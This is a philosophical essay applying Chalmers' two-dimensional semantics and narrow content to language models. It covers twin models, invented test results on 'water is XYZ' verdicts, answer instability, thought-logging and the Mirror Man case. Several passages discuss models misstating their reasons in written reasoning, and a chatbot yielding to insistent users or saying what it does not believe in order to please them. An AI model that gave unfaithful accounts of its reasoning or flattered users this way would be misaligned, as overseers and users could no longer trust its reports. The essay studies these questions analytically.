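Suppose that Oscar and his twin each think "there is water in my pool". Both should accept the thought in a scenario where the lakes and the pool of the person at the centre contain H2O, and also in one where the lakes and the pool contain XYZ. Both should reject it if the lakes contain XYZ and the pool contains H2O. Chalmers argues that they will agree about every other scenario too, and so will any other duplicate, even a brain in a vat that receives artificial signals. The brain can consider the hypothesis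 that it is surrounded by lakes of H2O, and should draw the same conclusions as Oscar.

The general argument has two steps. First, if a thinker can justify a thought by reasoning alone, a duplicate can justify the corresponding thought by the corresponding reasoning. Second, when a thinker considers a scenario, a duplicate considers the same one, because the neutral terms in its description leave no room for a Twin Earth difference. So if accepting a scenario commits one of them to a thought, it commits the other to the corresponding thought. (Critics have attacked the second step in particular, since it depends on there being enough neutral terms.)

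Burge's patient is a harder case, because the content of his belief depends on how other people use a word. Chalmers replies that the patient means by "arthritis" whatever his community means by it. He should therefore give up the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh if he accepts a scenario in which doctors use the word only for a disease of the joints, and keep it if he accepts one in which they use it more broadly. His duplicate in the other community should respond identically to both scenarios, because each man's concept depends on his community in the same way. Similarly, the primary intension of Putnam's concept "elm" picks out roughly the trees called "elm" around the centre, and that of his concept "beech" picks out roughly those called "beech". The two concepts therefore differ, although he cannot tell the trees apart.

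Chalmers grants that the environment nearly always helps to cause a thought's primary intension, but says it does so by changing the thinker's inner state. He also counts some secondary intensions as narrow, such as that of "circular", because they do not depend on what the thinker's surroundings contain. He suggests that a primary intension may depend partly on the state's role in the thinker's inner workings and partly on conscious experience, especially for concepts drawn from perception. Two systems that matched in every computation but differed in experience might then have different primary intensions.

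David Lewis and Frank Jackson developed close relatives of this account. Lewis proposed in 1979 that the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds with marked centres, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his view and Chalmers' together. But Lewis held, roughly, that our beliefs have whatever contents make them fit the world best, and did not define the set by what a thinker could work out a priori. Stalnaker objected that two-dimensionalists would need Lewis's theory of how beliefs get their contents to explain how an inner state gets its primary intension, and Chalmers answers that other internal explanations are available. Jackson's A-intensions and C-intensions correspond roughly to primary and secondary intensions. He holds that "water is H2O" expresses two propositions, a contingent one that chemists had to discover and a necessary one that anybody could know a priori.

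### The twin models

The twin models' training text predates chemistry, so they have no word for H2O and cannot consider whether water is H2O. They can still process the sentence "there is water in the lake". Suppose this sentence expresses a thought in each model. If the lake replaces the pool in the three scenarios from Oscar's pool, the two models should both accept or both reject the thought in each scenario. Their thoughts have the same primary intension. Their secondary intensions differ, because the Earth model's thought is true in worlds where the lake holds H2O and its twin's is true in worlds where the lake holds XYZ.

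A model's "water" might also work like Putnam's "elm" and pick out whatever the writers of its training text called "water". This would change the primary intension, but the twin models would still share it, because they have the same weights and would draw the same conclusions from any description of those writers.

All of this applies to the models only if they have thoughts. Chalmers defines the two intensions for beliefs, expectations and hypotheses, and bases the primary one on what a thinker should conclude from the description of a scenario. He thinks it is arguable that any language user's words come with norms of this kind, because having them is part of being a language user. If a language model is not a language user in that sense, there is nothing it should conclude from such a description, and its states have neither a primary nor a secondary intension.

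## Can a system that reflects badly have a content defined by ideal reflection?

Suppose a language model counts as a language user in Chalmers' sense, so that there are conclusions it should draw from the description of a scenario. It may still draw the wrong ones, or different ones when a user rewords the question. Chalmers defines a thought's primary intension by what the thinker should accept after ideal reasoning, so wrong or inconsistent answers don't show that the thought has no primary intension. But we need a way to tell what the right answer would be, and why it would be the model's answer and not merely ours.

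### What the idealization may change

A child sets out seven rows of eight chairs, counts them and says there are 54. If we defined her number concepts by the answers she gives, 54 would be correct and she could never miscount. On Chalmers's account, the correct answer is 56, because that is what she would be justified in concluding if she reasoned perfectly from the thought she has.

The idealization begins with the thinker's own thought, but the reasoning can be far better than hers. We can imagine her with unlimited time and memory, no lapses of attention and enough intelligence to follow any proof. We can't give her evidence from experience beyond the scenario she is considering, and we can't replace her concepts, because that would change the thought we are evaluating. But she may need additional concepts. A six-year-old can't consider a scenario in which the lakes hold XYZ until she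 learns what a molecule is, so the idealization has to let her learn this while her concept of water stays the same.

This is why a child or a poor reasoner can have primary intensions on Chalmers' view. Similarly, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, although nobody has worked out the answer, and beginners play by the same rules as grandmasters. (Some critics doubt that ideal reasoning always gives a verdict, even for adults.)

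With the child, we also have independent reasons to call 54 a slip, since she would probably correct it if she counted again, and so would the adults who taught her to count. With a language model, it is less clear what to idealize. There are at least four options:

| Source of the verdict | What the verdict is | What the weights leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | What the model outputs now | The prompt, and the rule for turning probabilities into an answer |
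| Unlimited reasoning | What it would settle on with endless time and memory | How to extend its memory, and what to do if it never settles |
| Rational commitment | What follows from its states by correct reasoning | Which of its answers are mistakes |
| Best interpretation | What a theorist assigns when making the most sense of it | What counts as making sense, and often facts about its surroundings |

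A model's actual answers are the easiest to collect. Once an engineer has fixed the prompts and a rule such as "take the most probable token", the twin models and the accidental copy will all give the same answers, so content defined by those answers is narrow. But defining content this way makes whatever the model outputs about a scenario correct by definition, as 54 would be for the child.

An obvious improvement is to let the model write out its reasoning without a length limit. However, a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Engineers could get round this limit by dropping the oldest text, summarising it or altering the network, and the model might reach a different conclusion in each case. If they keep the limit and always take the most probable token, the output must eventually repeat itself, because only finitely many texts fit in the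 window and each one determines the next token. The model might then alternate forever between "water is XYZ" and "no, it isn't". With unlimited memory, it might never settle or repeat. Beliefs defined by unlimited reasoning would sometimes depend on whether the model halts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that we can't always know whether a given system will halt, at least if we are algorithmic ourselves, and that this may limit what we can find out about a system's beliefs if they sometimes depend on halting.

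More reasoning also doesn't remove a systematic error. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model judges a scenario correctly in 60% of independent attempts. The majority verdict of 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. If the model judges correctly in only 40% of attempts, the majority verdict will be wrong about 98% of the time. Taking the majority amplifies whichever tendency the model already has, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether that tendency is toward the right verdict.

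Rational commitment comes closest to what Chalmers means. The standards of good reasoning don't have to come from the model, since seven eights are 56 whatever the model answers. But we have to know which concept the model is reasoning with. If it accepts "water is XYZ" for 94 out of 100 wordings of the same scenario, its "water" may pick out whatever fills the lakes, and the other six answers are mistakes. Or it may have a more complicated concept, for which the differences in those six wordings matter. The weights determine all 100 answers, but they don't distinguish mistakes from correct uses of the concept.

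What counts as a slip for the child depends partly on the practice of the people who taught her. For a model, the equivalents are the training text and the developers' aims. Both belong to its history, which an accidental copy lacks. If they determine what a model is committed to, the copy has no such commitments, and a primary intension defined by those commitments isn't narrow. Chalmers could reply that a slip is a departure from the simplest pattern that covers most of a system's answers, and the copy has the same pattern. But applying this definition requires weighing simplicity against fit, which is already a way of choosing the best interpretation.

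### Asking a network about XYZ

A researcher could try to find part of a network's primary intension for "water is XYZ" by describing scenarios and asking the network for a verdict on each. Chalmers requires that the descriptions avoid the word "water". She could write, "Chemists made a mistake. The clear liquid in our lakes, rivers and taps is XYZ, and it always has been," and then ask, "Is water XYZ?" She would need many paraphrases, because a single answer could depend on incidental wording.

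The paraphrases must keep the grammar of the question fixed. Suppose half of her 100 wordings begin "If it turns out that the lakes have always held XYZ" and the other half begin "If the lakes had always held XYZ". The network accepts that water is XYZ for 47 of the first 50, and that water would have been XYZ for 5 of the second 50. (All the figures in this test are invented.) The total, 52 out of 100, looks like guessing because it combines two kinds of question. They concern different intensions, and on Putnam and Kripke's view they should get opposite answers. She should therefore use only the first kind.

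Suppose she then writes 100 wordings of that kind for each of four scenarios and gets these results:

| Scenario (invented figures) | Accepts "water is XYZ" | Rejects it | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lakes have always held H2O | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| The lakes have always held XYZ | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| The lakes held H2O until 1900 and have held XYZ since | 46 | 43 | 11 |
| Half the lakes have always held H2O and half XYZ | 31 | 52 | 17 |

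If she counts a verdict only when the network gives it for at least 90 wordings, the thought is false in the scenario with H2O and true in the one with XYZ, but has no value in the other two, so the function is partial. With a threshold of 95, the thought would also have no value in the scenario where the lakes have always held XYZ. With a simple majority, it would be false where the lakes are divided. Nothing in the network favours one threshold over another, or this set of 100 wordings over a different set.

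Gaps are not always a defect. Chalmers allows a vague thought to have no value in some scenarios, and an English speaker might also hesitate over lakes whose contents changed in 1900. But if the network's concept were vague and its replies reflected this, we would expect most of them to be in the last column. Instead the network gives a definite answer for 89 of the 100 wordings, and those answers are almost evenly split. If the split depends on something irrelevant, such as which sentence comes first, it is probably noise, and the researcher has learned how the network handles sentence order but very little about its concept of water.

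Another problem is that the network was probably trained on philosophy, perhaps including Putnam's claim that XYZ is not water and thousands of summaries of it. Putnam was discussing a distant planet and assumed that our own lakes hold H2O, so his verdict doesn't carry over to a scenario in which our own lakes hold XYZ. A network that repeats his verdict will reject the sentence when it should accept it. The network may also have been trained on Chalmers's work and repeat the right answer from there. If the researcher replaces "XYZ" with a made-up formula and the 94 acceptances fall to 61, many of the earlier answers probably depended on those three letters, not on the liquid described.

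She could also ask about substances that philosophers seldom discuss, such as chalk or amber, or test a model, like the model of 1913, whose training text ends before Putnam published his example in the 1970s. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. People who have read Putnam may also change their verdicts, and we don't usually say that they have lost the concept of water. Everything a text-only network associates with "water" came from text, so there is no sharp line between the passages that gave it the concept and those that gave it a theory about the concept. In practice, she can test whether its verdicts follow the description of the liquid when the labels change.

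### How steady are real models?

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They cite Murray Shanahan and others, who observed that a slight change in a question can produce very different behaviour. They also describe a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which models' choices depended partly on what had already happened in the session. The models played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if it had earlier played the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change, but it tended to ask for less as responder if it had earlier been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research into how stable models' outputs are across prompts.

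More recent results are similar, although they don't concern scenarios. Translation is an extreme kind of rewording, and in the 2025 *ECLeKTic* test, models often answered a question correctly in one language but wrongly in another. In the 2026 tests by Du and colleagues, changing the number format changed some of a small model's maths answers, even though the wording was exactly the same. If verdicts about XYZ change as easily as these answers, a single reply is poor evidence about a primary intension.

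Chalmers thinks an unreliable model can still have beliefs. Consistently giving the right answer to a question suggests a true belief, and consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests a false one. When the answer depends on the prompt, he suggests treating the case as what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which someone has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context. This is sensible for beliefs, but it makes a primary intension harder to find. Someone who half-believes that the shop is open can still have a definite thought about the shop, but if a model's verdicts vary across scenarios because it has no settled concept of water, it has no definite thought to evaluate.

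Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies on the model's behalf. One is that each session produces a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which explains its varying outputs, so it sometimes says what it doesn't believe.

Chalmers has since defended a view close to the first reply. In a lecture in May 2026, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he proposed that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He takes these to be virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware. He uses the prefix to avoid settling whether the beliefs are real. On this view, a researcher who tests 100 wordings in 100 separate conversations is testing 100 quasi-agents, and their disagreement doesn't show that any one of them is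 confused. To study one quasi-agent, she would have to copy a conversation partway through and continue each copy with a different wording. Any content she finds would then depend on the tokens in that conversation as well as on the weights.

### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its verdict?

If a model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the researcher could check whether the verdict was a slip. She might find that the model had misread the scenario or had remembered Putnam. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the network was doing. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which suggests that models often misstate why they gave an answer. He also expects written reasoning to leave out important beliefs and goals.

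That study predates models trained to reason in writing before every reply, such as OpenAI's o1 (released in 2024), so it is weak evidence about current models. But the worry also applies to them, because training that rewards correct answers need not reward an accurate account of how the model found them.

Unfaithful text misleads anyone who reads it as a record of the network's inner process, and it also casts doubt on the plan to idealize a model by letting it reason for longer. If the network's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote anything, ten more pages would add justification rather than reflection. The researcher can test for this by changing a step halfway through, for instance from "the lakes have always held XYZ" to "the lakes have always held H2O", and letting the model continue. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. If the verdict changes,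 the written text was part of the reasoning, whether or not it also describes what happened in the layers.

### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers would like to work out a system's attitudes from the system itself rather than from what it writes. He takes the idea from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him alone. Donald Davidson's earlier version of the task allowed only facts about behaviour. Lewis knew his version was unrealistic because nobody has a complete description of anyone's brain, but we can come close to a complete description of a neural network.

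Chalmers uses the term computational interpretation for the task of working out what a system believes, wants and supposes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with any relevant facts about its environment. A thought-logging system would do this continuously. His example is a chess program, whose log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A system may have infinitely many beliefs, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Paris is in Spain, and so on. Chalmers therefore suggests limiting the log to active judgments or to the most significant attitudes. An ideal log would also include the system's reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it.

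He expects the work to take decades, and none of the current methods is close to sufficient. A probe predicts a fact from a network's activations, but to train one, a researcher must already know the right answers. She knows them for an Othello board, but the ideal verdict about a scenario is what she is trying to find out. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network trained to re-express the activations using a very large set of units, of which only a few are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Their largest auto-encoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at once. They used Claude itself to interpret the units, and just under half seemed to have an interpretation.

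Most of these units seem to correspond to concepts, and a list of active concepts does not determine which thoughts the system has. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 with probes that detect a name and a country in a small artificial world, and another probe that detects whether the network has joined the name to the country, as in the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. It is harder to tell whether the system believes a proposition, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

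Even a perfect log of a system's judgments would not give its primary intensions, because those depend on the judgments the system should make. But a log that included the system's reasons would help to identify mistaken judgments. If the network rejected "water is XYZ" because it remembered a passage from Putnam, the researcher could discount that judgment.

An interpreter who includes the environmental facts would log different thoughts for the twin models, which raises the old externalist problem. Chalmers offers three responses: include the environment, log only narrow content, or use the environment where it is known and descriptions elsewhere. He thinks an entry about "the clear liquid around here" would usually explain behaviour about as well as one about water.

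Chalmers called the paper a rough draft when it appeared in January 2025, and it still lacks some of the sections he planned. There seems to be no published version, since his *Curriculum Vitae*, which lists events up to June 2026, doesn't include one. This is only weak evidence, because the CV also leaves out his newer work on what we talk to when we talk to models.

### When two interpretations fit

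*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an objection that goes back to W. V. O. Quine. If a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, several incompatible interpretations may be equally good. A log of the system's thoughts would then depend on the interpreter's choices, and there might be no single series of beliefs to recover. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this account of attitudes or find and justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

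The invented test results show how such a tie could arise. One theorist says that by "water" the network means whatever fills the lakes, and that its few rejections of "water is XYZ" are slips. Another says that it means H2O, wherever it is, and that it usually accepts the sentence because it wants to please a user who seems to expect that answer. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A theorist who attributes different beliefs to a system can therefore often explain the same behaviour by also attributing different desires, as the second theorist does here.

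*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable theories of this kind imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. It also describes a strong version, on which having a belief just is being suitably interpretable as having it. On this version, if the two interpretations of "water" are equally good, there is no further fact about which is right. So it may be easy for a model to have beliefs but much harder for it to have beliefs with definite content.

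An interpreter who can look inside the network has more evidence than Davidson's interpreter. She could search for a feature that responds to what the user seems to expect, and reduce its activity. If the network then began to reject "water is XYZ", that would support the theorist who thinks it was trying to please the user. But she would first have to establish that the feature represents the user's expectations and not, say, the most common answer in similar conversations, which would again require interpreting part of the network.

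## What are the main objections to primary intensions as internal content?

Chalmers assumes that a complete description of a scenario, together with ideal reasoning, settles whether a thinker should accept a thought. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued against this assumption in 1999. If it is wrong even for people, a network may have no ideal verdict on XYZ for an interpreter to find.

### Does "water is H2O" follow from the description?

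Block and Stalnaker denied that reasoning alone could show, given a microphysical description of the world, that water is H2O. They imagined future historians, some studying Mark Twain and others Samuel Clemens, who find that the events in the two lives match exactly. The historians could suppose that two men led matching lives, but it is simpler to conclude that Twain was Clemens. On Block and Stalnaker's view, we likewise identify water with H2O because doing so simplifies our theory and helps explain why water boils and freezes as it does.

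Chalmers and Frank Jackson replied in 2001, roughly as follows:

1. Someone who knew the full description D could justifiably conclude that water is H2O without making any further observations.
2. She could therefore suppose that D is true, before observing anything, and reach the same conclusion under that supposition.
3. So she can justify "if D, then water is H2O" a priori.

She may appeal to simplicity along the way, but this adds no evidence, because D already contains all the evidence there is.

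Step 2 is the doubtful one. People may have learned from experience how far to trust simple theories, and someone who has observed nothing hasn't learned this. Chalmers can answer that D includes the whole history of science, with every simple theory that succeeded or failed. But D doesn't include the right way to weigh that history, so he has to assume that ideal reasoning supplies it. A critic who doubts that there are a priori standards of evidence won't grant this.

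Chalmers also asks for conclusive justification, whereas simplicity normally only makes a theory more probable. He needs all of D together to leave no room for error. That is plausible for water. Suppose a woman agrees that H2O fills the lakes, that she has drunk it all her life and that nothing else in the universe resembles it, but still wonders whether it is water. There doesn't seem to be anything left for her to discover.

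Even if Block and Stalnaker are right, the result is that some thoughts lack a value in some scenarios. Duplicates' thoughts would still have the same value wherever they have one, because Oscar and his twin, or the twin models, would give simplicity the same weight.

Ball, in *Two-Dimensionalism and the Social Character of Meaning*, accepts that ideal judgments may well define an intension but asks what purpose it serves. Anyone can stipulate a kind of content. Ball, for example, stipulates that every belief has the "z-content" that he is a genius. Primary intensions are supposed to be useful because they explain why "Hesperus is Hesperus", which is true in every scenario, is trivial while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative.

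Ball then imagines a thinker who agrees with W. V. O. Quine that any belief is open to revision. As Burge's patient gave up a belief about arthritis on his doctor's word, this thinker would in principle give up any belief if the evidence, especially from experts, went against it. Nothing is a priori for her, so none of her thoughts is true in every scenario. The account therefore can't distinguish the two sentences about Hesperus by whether they are a priori. But she could find the first trivial and the second informative, as we do.

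Chalmers had already answered Quine by distinguishing a change of belief from a change of concept. Roughly, if someone is sure that certain evidence would be no reason to reject a sentence, but rejects it when she gets that evidence, then either she has reasoned badly or the sentence now means something else to her. He can also accept much of Ball's objection. If a person would rightly let experts correct her about bachelors, then "bachelors are unmarried" isn't a priori for her, and her concept works like Putnam's "elm". But to show the same for "Hesperus is Hesperus", Ball needs a thinker who would be right to give it up, not merely one who would give it up. A chatbot that agrees with any user who insists will eventually output that seven eights are 54, and we don't conclude that arithmetic is open to revision for it.

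### Are there enough neutral words?

Even the best reasoning has to start from a description, and Chalmers bars "water", "arthritis" and most names from such descriptions. Laura Schroeter objects that he then needs a privileged language whose users can tell, by reasoning alone, which of its descriptions correspond to real possibilities. Doubts about whether reasoning can tell us this become doubts about whether the language exists and how we would recognise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer as doubters.

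Description theorists had a similar problem with "liquid", and it may extend to the terms of physics. "Charge" may name whatever property plays a certain part in our laws, and on some Twin Earth another property might play that part. That would leave Chalmers with only words for structure, cause and conscious experience. He can reply that the vocabulary only has to be neutral, and that nobody has to be able to list it.

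The argument that the twin models share a primary intension depends on the neutral words, because it requires both models to consider the same scenario. Suppose the writers on Twin Earth used "clear" for a slightly different property from ours, and the difference never showed up in their text. The twin models would process the same description, token for token, and give the same verdict, but about different scenarios. Their agreement would then not show that they share an intension.

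Schroeter also doubts that a thinker's dispositions need to settle on one verdict. Someone who first hears about the lakes of H2O might decide that water is H2O and that the lakes of XYZ hold an imitation. If she had heard about the lakes of XYZ first, she might have decided the opposite. An ideal reasoner would consider both kinds of lake together, but she might still have no reason to prefer either answer. Chalmers can say that the thought has no value in such a scenario, as he does with vague thoughts.

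Speaks (2009), in *Epistemic two-dimensionalism*, argues that ties of this kind cause more trouble than a few gaps. Suppose his beliefs about Mick Jagger fall into two groups of about equal weight. In the first, Jagger sang lead on "Sympathy for the Devil" and once enrolled at the London School of Economics. In the second, he was born in Kent in 1943 and helped to organise the Altamont concert. In some scenarios one man fits the first group and a different man fits the second. The description can't include the name to settle which of them is Jagger, and nothing else favours either. So the name picks out nobody there, and "Mick Jagger exists" is false.

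The sentence "If Mick Jagger exists, then it is not the case that one man fits the first group and another fits the second" is true wherever no two men divide the facts between them. It is also true wherever two men do, because Jagger doesn't exist there. So it is true in every scenario, and by Chalmers' thesis we should know it a priori. But someone who learns that Jagger exists obviously doesn't thereby learn that no two men divide the facts.

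Chalmers has a good answer. A description can mention a name without using it, so it can state whom the people around the centre call "Mick Jagger" and how they came by the name. In a scenario where some of the facts are true of one man and the rest are true of another, Jagger is the man the name's chain of use leads back to, as Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt suggests. The sentence is false in that scenario, which is enough to show that it is not a priori.

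A more general objection from Speaks still stands. On Chalmers' account, a description settles a sentence exactly when the conditional "if the description is true, so is the sentence" is a priori. We therefore have to know which conditionals are a priori before we can work out a primary intension, so primary intensions can't explain what it is to be a priori. Raatikainen, in *Chalmers and Semantics*, also finds some of the reasoning "somewhat circular". Someone who wants only an account of inner content can take the a priori for granted, but something still has to determine which conditionals are a priori. A network's weights determine which inferences it makes, but nothing in them marks some of those inferences as a priori.

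### Necessity and belief in one sentence

Soames and others have raised what is now called the nesting problem. It arises when an expression that concerns secondary intensions, such as "necessarily", governs one that concerns primary intensions, such as "believes". Gareth Evans's name "Julius", for whoever invented the zip, gives a clear case:

*Necessarily, if Ann correctly believes that Julius wore glasses, then Julius wore glasses.*

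This is obviously true. Suppose, though, that a belief report concerned only primary intensions. The primary intension of "Julius wore glasses" is true wherever the inventor of the zip wore glasses. In one possible world, Rosa invented the zip and wore glasses, while the man who actually invented it never wore them. Ann, in that world, has a belief with this primary intension, and her belief is correct because of Rosa. So the first half of the conditional is true there. But under "necessarily" we evaluate "Julius wore glasses" by its secondary intension, which concerns the actual inventor in every world, and he never wore glasses in Rosa's world. The conditional is therefore false in that world, so the whole sentence is false.

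Chalmers' account of belief reports avoids this result because it requires the right secondary intension as well as a suitable primary one. Ann's belief in that world is about Rosa, so it isn't the belief that Julius wore glasses, and the first half of the conditional is false. A harder version replaces belief with the a priori: "Necessarily, if it is a priori that Julius invented the zip if anyone did, then Julius invented the zip if anyone did." This version involves no believer whose thought could be about Rosa. Chalmers and Brian Rabern (2014) conceded that it raises a real puzzle and extended the two-dimensional framework to deal with it.

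Speaks finds a related problem in reports of what people say. He can never remember which of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" goes with the morning, so he thinks the two names have the same primary intension when he uses them. A friend who can tell them apart says that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. If Speaks can truly report "He said that Hesperus is not Phosphorus", he can just as truly report "He said that Hesperus is not Hesperus". The friend, who can report Speaks' words, seems forced to agree.

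A two-dimensionalist should probably deny that the names are alike for Speaks. If he uses each name for whatever other people call by that name, they differ for him, just as "elm" and "beech" differ for Putnam. Speaks objects that he would then know a priori what things are called, but this isn't so strange for someone who knows little about a thing beyond its name.

These problems concern the meaning of English sentences, and a thought could have a primary intension even if nobody ever worked out the grammar of "necessarily". They matter more to an engineer who logs a network's thoughts, because each log entry is a belief report.

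### Mirror Man

The objections so far are compatible with duplicates sharing a primary intension, provided that thinkers have primary intensions and that there are enough neutral words. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that this sharing is itself the problem. *Précis of narrow content* (2020) summarises their case from the book *Narrow Content* (2018). They assign contents to particular thoughts, each of which occurs in one thinker. A thought's qualitative profile consists of its intrinsic features and its relations to the rest of its thinker's inner life, described without reference to any particular thing. A way of assigning contents is narrow if thoughts with the same profile always get the same content.

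Some narrow assignment of content certainly exists, since a theorist could give every thought the content that 2 + 2 = 4, and duplicate thoughts would then share it. But a useful narrow content should at least yield the truth value that a thought really has, once we specify the circumstances in which the thought occurs. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that each natural way of specifying those circumstances fails for some pair of duplicate thoughts. Their cases have close parallels among language models.

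| What we specify | Duplicate thoughts that differ in truth value | A parallel with networks |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Two people in identical offices think "I am in room 250", and one is in room 251 | Two copies of a model output "I am running in Oregon", and one is running in Ohio |
| The world and the thinker | Loop Lady's inner life repeats endlessly, and a thought that is true in one round is false in another | A model names the same current president on 19 and 21 January 2025 |
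| The world, the thinker and the time | Mirror Man has one true thought and one false one at the same moment | One model serves two conversations at once |

The left and right halves of Mirror Man's body and brain are perfect mirror images. He sees the philosopher Kit Fine on one side and a perfect wax copy of Fine on the other. With each half of his brain he thinks "That is human". One thought is true and the other is false, but both have the same profile and belong to the same thinker at the same time in the same world.

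We could add the thought itself to the list of things to specify. This always works, because any two thoughts then differ in at least one item on the list. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that it makes the requirement nearly empty. All thoughts could then have the same content, a rule that assigns "true" to a thought and a world if the thought is true in that world, and "false" otherwise. This rule would get every truth value right but would contain no information about what anyone thinks.

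*Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) gives an unusually complete reply, distinguishing five interpretations of the case and arguing that internalism survives all of them. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, asks why we should count Mirror Man as one agent rather than conjoined twins. If he is two agents, specifying the thinker is enough to tell the two thoughts apart. Others, including Chalmers, suggest that the left and right halves differ qualitatively, so the two thoughts are not duplicates. Jerzak adds that if they did count as duplicates, their contents would depend on their surroundings only in a very weak sense. He believes that oranges and lemons contain mirror-image forms of one molecule, and nobody thinks a lemon is a lemon only because of its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, however, that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples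 that don't involve mirror images or divided brains.

Jerzak also questions whether Mirror Man has separate thoughts. Stalnaker denied that we can identify a belief independently of its content and then ask what content it would have had elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to weighing "that thing over there" when the phrase could refer to a dog, its leg or its fur. We also can't identify the thought as the belief that water is wet, because Oscar and an expert chemist both have that belief with different narrow contents. In a network, the candidates for the thought include the activations for one token at one layer, the activations for the whole sentence, and everything the network has computed so far. If content belongs only to the whole agent, Mirror Man never has two thoughts to compare. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have since conceded that some of their arguments against this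 whole-agent view are not decisive.

Byrne (2020), who is not an internalist, criticizes the book in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*. He thinks that its framework is poorly suited to the question and that the case against internalism is stronger in a more traditional framework.

### One network, many conversations

The Mirror Man case requires a perfectly symmetrical brain, which nobody has, but a language model's weights serve many conversations at the same time. Suppose two customers of an online shop open a chat with its assistant simultaneously, and each types "I posted the parcel this morning." One of them did, and the other is lying. Both conversations have the same system prompt, and the activations match. If the network's state represents that the customer has posted the parcel, that representation is true in one conversation and false in the other. A defender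 of Mirror Man's unity has to argue that both halves of his brain belong to one thinker. Anyone who identifies the thinker with the model's weights has already granted that both conversations belong to one thinker.

The natural response is to identify the thinker with a single running instance, meaning one conversation. This is close to Chalmers' recent proposal that we talk to quasi-agents bound to the memory of a conversation. The shop then has two thinkers, like the two people in identical offices, and specifying the thinker gives the right truth values. The shared content is roughly that the person I am talking to posted a parcel this morning.

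Defining an instance takes some care, though. Software that runs language models can store the activations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them for another prompt that opens with the same tokens. If the shop's software does this, the network processes the customers' sentence once and uses the stored activations for both replies. There is then arguably only one state, true for one conversation and false for the other. Specifying the thought, which was supposed to work in every case, doesn't help unless we count each use of the stored activations as a separate thought. The text is the same too, so we have to tell the two instances apart by which customer typed it and which will read the reply.

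This does not make the content wide. Theories of narrow content have always let a thinker's surroundings, such as the office he is sitting in, supply the point at which we evaluate a thought. The shared content also isn't empty, unlike the universal rule. A state for "I never received the parcel" would have a different content, and the difference helps to explain why the assistant goes on to ask for a tracking number in one case and an address in the other. Jerzak complains that the book largely neglects this use of content to explain and predict behaviour. This use suits parallel instances best, because both customers get the same next-token probabilities, whichever of them is lying.

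Indexing to an instance fails if one instance can contain duplicate thoughts. Ordinary language models mostly prevent this because they keep track of word order, so the same sentence produces different activations the second time it appears in a conversation. But an engineer could build a security system that applies one network to pictures from two rooms and treats the pictures as an unordered pair. If one room contains a person, the other contains a perfect wax copy, and the pictures match exactly, the activations will match too. The network will represent "that is human" twice, correctly for the person and incorrectly for the wax copy. The two computations are exact copies rather than mirror images, so the reply about left and right doesn't apply.

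Such a system also raises a problem about reasoning. The thought "that is human" on one side follows a priori from itself but not from its double, and content that the two thoughts share can't explain this difference. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore prefer, with some reservations, to look at relations between thoughts. They imagine four identical spheres at the corners of a square, with A connected only to B and C only to D. Each sphere has the same place in the arrangement, but A is connected to B and not to C. Similarly, whether the security system treats two representations as being of one person or of two could depend on an internal link between them.

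Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, would drop the demand that duplicates share content. They take internalism to be the view that a thinker's internal state determines what the thinker represents, and they include particular events in that state as well as the events' qualities. Mirror Man's two thoughts might both be about "the person that caused this experience", where "this" picks out a different experience in each thought. The contents then differ, although everything that distinguishes them is inside him. They also think an assignment should count only if it gives thoughts the contents they really represent, which excludes the universal rule. Chalmers thinks a view of this kind is "internalist enough to be interesting".

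This may be the best way out for people, but it gives up the kind of narrow content that was attractive for networks. Twin models would no longer be guaranteed to share the content of their thoughts, only its general form, because each model's thoughts would point to its own states. An engineer with only the weight file could learn the form but not the particular events, which occur only when somebody runs the network. Bourget and Mendelovici also mean conscious experiences, and a security system may not have those, even though it has activations that a thought could point to.

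## Can a system think with no sensory contact with the world?

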